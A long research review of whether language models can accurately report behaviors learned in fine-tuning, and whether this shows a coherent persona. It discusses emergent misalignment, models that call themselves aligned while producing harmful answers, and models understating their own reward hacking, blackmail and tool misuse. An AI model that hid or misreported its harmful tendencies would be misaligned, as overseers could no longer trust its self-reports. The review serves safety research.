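# Language models' self-knowledge of learned behaviors as evidence of a coherent persona

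## What models can say about their training, and what a coherent persona would add

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer users as an assistant. Some of these models can describe habits they picked up in later training, even though no training example described those habits. Researchers call this ability behavioral self-awareness. It has drawn attention since January 2025, partly because developers could learn how a model behaves by asking it, if its account of itself were reliable. The accurate answers might come from a character with stable traits and some knowledge of them, or from a more limited process that happens to give the right answer.

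Suppose a researcher takes a finished assistant model and trains it further only on choices between guaranteed money and a gamble. One item might offer a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $120. The model learns to choose the gamble every time. The items contain no labels marking either option as risky and no questions about the model itself. When the researcher later asks in a fresh conversation, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", the model answers "risk".

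Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It can give the model a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as preferring risky bets. A self-report is anything a model says about its own behavior or traits when asked, even a one-word answer. Behavioral self-awareness is the ability to describe a learned behavior without seeing examples of it in the prompt. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) adds the condition that the training data must demonstrate the behavior only implicitly. The paper studies this ability in models with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples.

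Going from many choices to one general word is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses its fine-tuning data to answer a very different kind of prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) lists the risk example alongside cases that have nothing to do with the model itself. In one, a model learns only the distances and directions from a code-named city to other cities, and can then give the city's real name. If a model can work out "Tokyo" from a list of distances, it may not need a special faculty of self-knowledge to work out "risk" from a list of gambles.

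### The 2025 finding and a reproduction

*Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), a paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others in Evans's research group, showed that fine-tuned models could state behaviors they had learned only from examples, with no training in self-report. The paper used three settings. In the first, models chose between gambles and sure payments. In the second, they learned to write insecure code, such as C programs with deliberate memory leaks. In the third, they played Make Me Say, a game in which the model has a fixed number of turns to get an unsuspecting partner to say a target word. The model loses if it says the word itself or if the partner guesses its aim.

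Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, rebuilt all three settings with open models. They fine-tuned by way of an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes (W + (α/r)BA)x. B and A are thin matrices whose product has rank r, far smaller than the dimensions of W, and α sets the strength of the change. Training alters only A and B. With adapters on every layer, the models gave self-aware answers at these rates:

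| Setting | Model | Sample question | Share of self-aware answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 0.82 |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 0.72 |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which word do you want the user to say? | 0.68 |

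Other questions came at the same behavior from further off. The risk model had to rate its own appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and to say which way its fine-tuning had pushed it when choosing between lotteries. The word-game models had to define the word they wanted to hear, or name a film with that word in its title. (The paper gives the rank of these adapters as 32 beside the results and 64 in its appendix. The difference probably matters little, since a rank-one adapter on a single layer did about as well on risk and code.)

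Bozoukov and colleagues give no figure for the same models before fine-tuning, so the table does not show how much training changed the rates. A model guessing at random would answer the risk question correctly half the time, and a model that tends to understate the quality of its code might call it insecure without having been trained to write bad code. Luck is a less likely explanation for the word game results, because a random pick from ten words is right only one time in ten. The decline from 1.00 to 0.68 is also weak evidence about which behaviors are easier to report, because both the underlying model and the questions differ between settings.

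Even with a baseline, rates of this kind would show only that a model's self-reports match its behavior, and self-knowledge also requires that the reports arise from the process they describe. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call reports that meet the first condition faithful and those that meet the second grounded. A self-report can be faithful without being grounded. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so, not because it inspected its own architecture. The risk model's self-report of "risk" could in principle be correct for the same reason.

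A stronger requirement is privileged access, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) defines as a report's dependence on internal states beyond what the input provides. The risk answer arguably passes, since nothing in the question reveals the training. It does less well against a stricter standard, which requires the model to know something about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioral data lacks, because anyone who had read the model's choices would also have said "risk".

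### The persona selection model

According to one influential account, training on gambles can change what a model says about itself because training acts on personas, which are characters with traits and values that a model enacts when it writes. This account, set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at the AI company Anthropic, starts with pre-training, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to continue documents of every kind. To continue a story or a forum thread well, the model has to model the people in it, so it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later phase that produces an assistant, refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant. On this account, users talk to something like a character in a story that the model is generating.

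The formal statement, set out in *The Persona Selection Model*, treats training as the weighing of evidence. Pre-training leaves the model with a distribution over possible Assistants: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each training example pairs an input x with an output y, and it raises the weight of every hypothesis about the Assistant that would have predicted y. For a candidate character c, Bayes' rule gives

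P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious character takes the gamble one time in five and a daring character four times in five. Each gamble in the training data then multiplies the odds of "daring" over "cautious" by four, and ten of them multiply the odds by about a million. A model that has shifted this far toward a daring Assistant will choose gambles, and it will also answer as a daring character when someone asks the Assistant about its tastes. Marks and colleagues do not take the arithmetic literally. They consider the strict view, that fine-tuning simply is conditioning on evidence, somewhat too strong for the results so far.

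In their clearest example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who uses those names probably lives in that century, and the training seems to have selected such a persona.

People can reasonably disagree about how much this supports the theory. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could have explained most of its evidence even if the results had been the opposite. If training on insecure code had left a model well-behaved, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked egregious rather than careless, and that the opposite bird result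 would have been hard to explain away. The commenter disputed the first point and largely granted the second. It seems fair to ask for predictions made in advance, and the gambling model is an obvious case to make them about.

The theory also does not predict a coherent persona, meaning one set of traits that accounts for both a model's behavior across tasks and its self-reports. Marks and colleagues decline to claim that the Assistant is a single, consistent character across contexts. In their account, training leaves a distribution over possible characters, and each conversation narrows it further. A model could therefore take risks with lotteries but be cautious about medical questions without contradicting the theory. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues identify a direction in several models' activations that tracks how strongly a model is in its usual Assistant mode. Movement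 along this direction predicts when a model slips into uncharacteristic bizarre or harmful behavior, which suggests that the default character is only loosely fixed.

It is also uncertain how much of a model's behavior any persona explains. Anthropic's shorter version of *The Persona Selection Model* expresses confidence that personas explain an important part of model behavior, but less confidence that they explain all of it or will stay as important as post-training grows. The full post describes a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate view adds a router, a simple learned mechanism that picks which persona to enact.

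The router matters most for self-reports. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If post-training rewards broad knowledge but also rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth about himself when he said "I don't know", even though the system as a whole has that knowledge. In such a case, a persona's sincere self-reports would still be unreliable evidence about the model's behavior.

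One small experiment in the post suggests that some traits affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip, where heads would bring a task the model likes and tails a task it dislikes. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across variants of the test, the underlying pre-trained model mostly gave the two nearly equal probabilities. A shoggoth with its own preferences would produce this result, but so would Assistant traits that leak into other text, and Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles the question.

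*On the functional self of LLMs* (July 2025), by the pseudonymous safety researcher eggsyntax, asks whether models develop a "functional self", a persistent cluster of values, preferences, outlooks and behavioral tendencies. This self would differ both from the assistant role that developers specify and from the brief roles that a prompt can call up. In the extreme case, a model would play the assistant faithfully in every test without having taken on the assistant's values. The proposal also distinguishes the functional self from the self-model, which is what the model represents about itself, and leaves the question of how the self-model affects the functional self to experiment. One commenter objected that the assistant role is too vague for anything to count as a departure from it, so a supposed hidden self may only be the model filling in what the role leaves unspecified. In reply, eggsyntax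 accepted that this was possible but said that models keep expressing certain values that no specification gave them.

### Three explanations of an accurate report

The most ambitious explanation of the answer "risk" is that the model has an integrated character that knows itself. On this view, one trait produces both the gambles and the answer. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that people who give models personality questionnaires already assume something like this, since they treat what a model says as a prediction of what it does. If the assumption held, a developer could predict much of a model's behavior from a few questions. A developer who learned that a model favors risky lotteries could reasonably worry about its investment advice.

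A persona could also answer in character without any inner access. A model that has settled on playing a gambler might say it likes risk because that is what gamblers say. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the role-play account of Murray Shanahan and colleagues to argue that self-reports belong to the character and tell us little about the model, because the same model can play one character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a released model that gave three incompatible accounts of itself depending on how the question was framed. The paper argues that a system with a real self-model should know which description is its own and be able to correct the others when shown evidence. This is a sensible test, but a model that fails it on consciousness, where nobody can check the answer, might still pass it on gambling.

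The most modest explanation is a local link between one behavior and its description, which doesn't require a coherent persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model already has an internal representation of a concept such as risk, which many of its circuits use. In their account, fine-tuning pushes the model's activity toward that representation, so the model both makes risky choices and uses the word "risk" to describe them. This is similar to the effect of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behavior. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly suggest that models may adopt "context-specific" personas rather than have any unified awareness.

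| Explanation | Traits nobody trained | Conflicts between word and deed | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated character | Related traits shift together, in conduct and in self-report | Rare; when conduct changes, the report follows | A shared cause, so that altering it moves both |
| Persona answering in character | Self-reports follow the stereotype, whether or not conduct does | Common where the model departs from the stereotype, or where framing changes the role | A representation of the type of character, with no dependence on this model's own conduct |
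| Local link | Little change outside the trained concept | Common across topics; each behavior and its description can shift alone | Separate representations for separate behaviors |

The three explanations share some predictions, so whether a test can distinguish them depends on which traits it uses. If the gambling model also says that it would enjoy skydiving, the answer fits all three, because skydiving falls under the concept of risk. A better test would use traits that correlate with risk-taking in people but don't involve risk themselves. The human profile that Kocielnik and colleagues use is high in openness and extraversion and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. If the gambling model described itself as outgoing and disorganized, and then behaved that way in tasks with no stakes, that would be good evidence for an integrated character. The in-character explanation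 would be enough if the model only described itself that way, and a local link would be enough if it did neither.

Of the three original settings, the word game probably provides the least evidence about character, even though a hidden aim sounds like the most personal thing a model could disclose. No familiar type of person wants others to say "ring", so there is hardly a stereotype for a persona to draw on. A local link could explain the model's answers more easily, because training that makes "ring" and its associations more likely would help the model pick the word from a list, define it, or name a film with the word in its title, all without any representation of wanting something.

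## What models report after a behavior is trained in

A persona has hardly any stereotype to follow in the word game, and none when its preferences are chosen at random. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes. The researchers drew five random weights between -100 and +100 for each character, which determined all of that character's choices. The models saw 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, but were not shown the weights.

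### A hundred sets of preferences in one model

A character picks whichever option has the higher weighted sum:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ), for i = 1 to 5.

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, wᵢ is the weight, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. If condos range from 500 to 2,500 square feet, a condo of 2,100 square feet gets 0.8. With invented numbers, one of Macbeth's choices might look like this:

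| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Weight × A | Weight × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −32 | −12 |
| Ceiling height | +70 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 21 | 56 |
| Walkability | +20 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 18 | 8 |
| Natural light | −10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −7 | −5 |
| Quiet | +55 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 11 | 33 |
| Sum | | | | 11 | 80 |

This Macbeth chooses condo B, although A is larger, brighter and in a more walkable area. The training example contains only the two descriptions and the letter B.

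The researchers gave the trained models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each attribute influenced their decisions. For GPT-4o, these estimates correlated 0.84 with the random weights, so the model had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, they told the model to consider a choice and report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model never saw its own answers, so it could not work out its preferences from them.

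After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's reported weights correlated 0.54 with the weights it used. The correlation was only 0.10 before fine-tuning, so common sense about what people want in a condo explains almost none of the result. The reports are still far from precise, since a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74, close to the best result they cite for people reporting their own weights, about 0.80. The training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained in. The models seem to have learned something general about reporting, although part of the gain could come from using the -100 to +100 scale more consistently.

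An accurate report does not need a single character behind it, because one model reported a hundred unrelated sets of preferences. An integrated character could still be describing the parts it plays, as an actor can, but the accuracy of the reports would then be evidence only about the parts. The result is also hard to explain if models simply answer as a familiar type of person would, since Macbeth's dislike of large condos, for example, could not have been inferred from Shakespeare. Some link between the particular choices and the particular report must have formed during training.

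It is less clear how the models' reports are linked to the choices they learned. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect, and allow that training on the choices may simply have taught them to give matching reports as a side effect. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the models may be recalling stored facts about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as it happens. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of several sizes, all of them learned the choices, but only the largest began to report them accurately.

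Training can even make reports worse. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the score for naming the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A second training method, which rewarded avoidance directly, reached the same compliance and lowered the score to 0.07. The paper attributes this second result to the model learning to suppress the words themselves, which would make it harder for the model to name the ingredients it avoids.

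### Models made harmful and then repaired

Macbeth's taste in condos need not be related to Thor's taste in refrigerators, so these preferences are a poor test of whether a model's traits form a coherent whole. Emergent misalignment is a better test, because narrow training seems to change many traits at once. In the best-known case, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

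*The Persona Selection Model* proposes that the bad examples select a malicious Assistant. One piece of evidence is that the harm depends on what the examples imply about the character. If the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly harmful, presumably because the Assistant is just following instructions. If a single malicious character did take over, the model's description of itself should change along with its conduct.

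Vaugrante and colleagues tested this on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They fine-tuned each on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effects by training on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, they had 15 models.

Each model rated itself on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest, in four formats. In three of them, it picked a word, gave a number from 0 to 10, or rated how well a statement described it. In the fourth, less direct format, the prompt contained a rule, for example that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers scored the language of the reply. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 after the harmful training, then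 fell to 0.19 after the repair.

The researchers measured behavior with 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and had another model score the answers for harm. Across the 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harm scores. The researchers also asked the models what they would do in hypothetical situations, and their answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the harm scores.

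I would count this as good evidence for coherence by the standards of behavioral tests, were it not for the smaller models.

 

| Model | Measured harm | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, trivia, after repair | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Mini, trivia, after repair | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Full, trivia, after repair | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Full, insecure code, before repair | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Nano, insecure code, before repair | 0.21 | 0.35 |

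The two scores measure different things, so comparing models within a column makes more sense than comparing the columns. The repaired nano trivia model was more harmful than the full-size model trained on insecure code, yet it described itself as much better. Repair lowered its self-rating from 0.65 to 0.14 but its harm score only from 0.73 to 0.60. If one trait produced both the conduct and the self-report, they should not have diverged this much.

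Part of the gap may come from how Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm. They generated ten answers to each prompt and kept only the worst. A model that gives nine safe answers and one terrible one would get a high harm score but could still fairly call itself mostly harmless. The three original models, which are all harmless and describe themselves that way, also strengthen the correlation. Without them, the paper's published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.67.

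Vaugrante and colleagues caution that a model trained on harmful data may call itself misaligned as just another learned behavior, without introspection. They still consider self-reports a useful warning sign alongside tests of behavior.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

That signal fails completely in some models. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets and gave each resulting model 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems. Each pair described a clearly aligned system, such as a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and a clearly misaligned one, such as a system that considers gender equality unnecessary. The model had to say which system it resembled more.

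Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet within ten attempts, these models also gave harmful answers, the insecure-code model to 65% of the test prompts, the legal model to 92% and the security model to 97%. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent-persona models and the second inverted-persona models.

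Scoring a model by whether any of ten attempts is harmful makes it seem worse than its typical answer. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of being harmful, at least one of the ten would be harmful about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The insecure-code model might therefore be safe in most of its answers, and its choice of the aligned description might be more accurate than it seems. This scoring cannot explain the difference between the groups, though, because the coherent-persona models scored lower than the insecure-code model (87% to 93%) and still identified with the misaligned system.

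On the trait questions from the GPT-4.1 experiments, the inverted-persona models rated their own misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original model rated its own at 0.04. A choice between two descriptions does not show a partial shift like this, because a model that rates itself somewhat below the midpoint can still pick the aligned system every time. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code also gave themselves lower misalignment ratings than the trivia models gave themselves, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to from the headline figures.

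In another test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was low-harm, but 14% of the time when it was high-harm. The risky-finance model picked its own high-harm answers 99% of the time, while the coherent-persona models picked their own low-harm answers at or below chance.

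The test's design helps explain these numbers. A harmful answer was always paired with a harmless alternative, and a low-harm answer with a harmful one. A model could therefore get the insecure-code model's results by picking the harmless text nearly every time, without recognizing its own writing. The risky-finance model seems to have done the reverse and favored the harmful text. "Coherent" is a generous label for the first group, since those models also fail to identify many of their own answers. Models in both groups appear to choose the text that fits their self-description, and the first group's self-description fits its harmful answers better than the other group's does.

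The split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as well as in Qwen. Llama models trained on the same three datasets chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, and those trained on the other three chose the aligned one 86% to 99% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues do not know which property of the data causes the split.

### Right about the code, wrong about the character

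In the reproduction by Bozoukov and colleagues, a model trained on insecure code usually called its code insecure. Together with the inverted-persona result, this suggests that a model can describe a learned behavior correctly but its general character incorrectly. A local link between writing insecure code and the word "insecure" would produce this pattern.

The comparison is only suggestive, because Bozoukov and colleagues used a different training setup and a related model specialized for programming, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The two answers are also compatible, since a well-meaning but careless programmer could truthfully say that his code is insecure and that he means no harm. But the inverted-persona model gives harmful advice on other subjects, which is evidence against reading it as merely careless. Asking one model both questions would easily improve the comparison.

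Other evidence casts doubt on whether emergent misalignment installs a stable character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked harmful models "Who are you?" 100 times each. In most cases the answers split into many different accounts of the model's identity, and fewer of them named the model or its developer correctly. The models' ability to tell their own summaries from another model's also fell to about chance in nearly every case. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described its identity largely as before, but it too became worse at recognizing its own summaries.

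Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training destabilizes the aligned character without replacing it with a coherent misaligned one. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, since a model could lose the ability to identify its developer and still be reliably malicious, just as a person with amnesia can keep his temperament.

Their other experiments suggest that self-description and behavior are more closely connected. Training a model to recognize its own summaries before the harmful training reduced the later misalignment more consistently than the other kinds of preparation they tried. Training models on randomly labeled versions of the same task made the misalignment worse. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a harmful model, the harmfulness carried over. These results do not show that the original reports were accurate.

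Weckauff and colleagues are cautious even about models whose reports match their behavior. A malicious Assistant would naturally say that it resembles the misaligned system, so these reports too may only be in-character answers.

The inverted-persona models are harder to explain this way, because a malicious character that answers in character ought to identify itself as malicious. If the character is lying, it is odd that the models trained on bad medical advice readily admit to being misaligned, and that the inverted-persona models partly reveal themselves on the trait questions. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without much affecting those behind self-description. Their preliminary analysis of the models' activations is consistent with this.

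## Whether self-descriptions are about the particular model

The inverted-persona models described themselves as aligned, and most AI assistants would probably do the same. When an assistant says it would correct a user's mistake, its answer may reflect self-knowledge or only knowledge of how assistants usually behave. Researchers distinguish the two by comparing a model's predictions about itself with predictions from a source that has no introspective access to that model.

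### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the comparison that several later studies adapted. They asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if it were told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers checked each prediction by giving the same model the actual prompt in a separate conversation. They did not let the model reason in writing, so it could not write out "Fuji" and then read off the letter.

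Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, about 17 points lower. A shortage of examples does not explain the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6% at predicting GPT-4o.

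Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behavior after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further on questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by partly working out the answer it would give, then computing a property of that answer.

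Self-simulation would also explain where the ability failed. The models could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character, which depend on long outputs that a model cannot work out in one step. The training also did not consistently help on less familiar tests of self-knowledge. The models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user, which is more like a disposition than the second letter of a word is. Llama predicted whether hints or follow-up questions would sway it with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

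The gap on simple tasks has another possible explanation. GPT-4o and Llama are very different networks, so GPT-4o might learn Llama's habits badly when a close relative of Llama would learn them well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity. They tested 21 open models, including pairs that differed only in the random starting point of their training. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical one S₂, they measured how strongly a model prefers S₁ as

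Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked each model directly which sentence was better English. A model with privileged access should give answers that track its own probabilities more closely than those of a near twin.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word in a text. Models predicted similar models somewhat better than dissimilar ones, but being the same model gave no further benefit. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

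This does not refute the earlier result, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found such training necessary. A model can also answer questions about grammar from general knowledge, such as the rule for subject-verb agreement, and may never need to use its own probabilities.

Later results are similarly mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. Each model's predictions about the other were as accurate as the other's predictions about itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside predictors more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

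In Lindsey's view, this kind of evidence shows that a language model can model itself better than other models can, because it has access to its own learned abstractions, but does not show that it is explicitly aware of its own processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

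### Nine evaluations of ordinary models

A persona is supposed to appear as tendencies across many situations, and the second letter of one answer is weak evidence of those. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict such tendencies. Seven of their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (here, picking an answer that earns more points even though the model believes it is wrong), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened. The other two had the model play an airline's customer service agent, and measured how often it broke company policy and how often it handed the customer to a human. The study tested nine models from six labs, three of them both with and without reasoning, so its results list twelve "models".

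Each evaluation has several conditions, which in the sycophancy evaluation are academic subjects. The model answers 20 questions in each subject, a user insists that a different answer is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. In a separate conversation, the model predicts this rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which counts as a score of zero.

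Blandfort and Pawar varied what the predictor knew and whom the question was about:

| Information given | Whose behavior the question is about | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to a different model | The model under test | 0.28 |
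| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each asked about itself (average) | 0.35 |

The 0.24 does not by itself show even modest self-knowledge, because the model can read the test items and work out what any AI agent would probably do. The question about "capable AI agents in general" measures how accurate such predictions are. Answers to it were at least as accurate as the model's answers about itself (the difference was 0.03 in favor of the general question, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.10).

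A first-person question might also draw out something about a model that the general question misses. If so, a model's own first-person answers should predict its behavior better than other models' answers about themselves. Instead, the average of the other models' answers predicted it better, 0.35 to 0.24, though averaging gives them a slight advantage by canceling out some of their errors. A fairer test compares each model's answers with the behavior of every model in turn. The answers correlated 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and 0.25 with that of the others, so they describe other models almost as well as the one answering.

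The history control tests whether a model makes special use of its own record. Given another model's measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behavior better than the model itself did from the same rates. The useful information was in the record and available to any reader.

These failures would mean little if the models all behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's measurable variation is specific to it, as

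1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. For example, if r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, about 56% of the variation would be specific to the model. The estimate is only about 4% for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for the airline evaluations, where a self-aware model would have the most to report. Even with the exact items, self-predictions in the airline evaluations correlated only 0.11 with policy violations and 0.22 with handovers. These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the final test had only seven conditions per model and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation.

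Self-predictions from the exact items carried a small signal beyond shared knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' behavior could predict, these self-predictions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behavior (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). The correlation came mainly from the evaluations of demographic bias and sycophancy. It could reflect slight self-knowledge, but it could also come from a model interpreting the items differently from the other models. Direct self-reports added no detectable signal beyond shared knowledge.

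First-person wording clearly made models' predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates that were on average 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (for example, 25% rather than 40%). With the exact items, the difference was 0.09. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is desirable, asking about the model itself raised the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned.

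This pattern fits a persona answering in character. If developers train their assistants toward similar characters, as the persona selection model would allow, each assistant could describe the shared character fairly well, with some flattery, but have little knowledge of how its own behavior differs from it. Blandfort and Pawar give a simpler but compatible account, in which models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies.

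Frontier models' direct self-reports did not clearly score higher than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the difference was 0.02 in favor of frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Several frontier models also never misbehaved in some evaluations, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. The researchers could not tell whether those models were safe or had recognized the test, and could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

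### How far the result reaches

These findings and the implanted-preference results can both hold. The implanted weights were random, so a general picture of AI assistants would not help GPT-4o report how strongly its version of Macbeth weighs ceiling height.

The tasks also differ in what a model has to know. Macbeth's weights enter into every choice about condos, so a single decision could activate the information needed for the report. But no single conversation shows how often a model gives in on one subject compared with another. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such rates are hard to report because they exist only in how the model would respond across many prompts, and no single pass through the network represents them.

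The correlation score also doesn't measure a kind of self-knowledge that the gambling model might have. A model could know that it is unusually sycophantic without knowing whether it is more sycophantic about law or chemistry. It would score zero in this study, although a developer would find its general warning useful. But the models also did poorly at reporting overall levels. Their direct self-reports understated harmful behavior, by 0.42 on average in the evaluation of tool misuse.

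Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve self-prediction in four models by training each on a record of its own behavior. The models became better at predicting the behavior in the training data, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations, or between predicting single answers and predicting overall rates.

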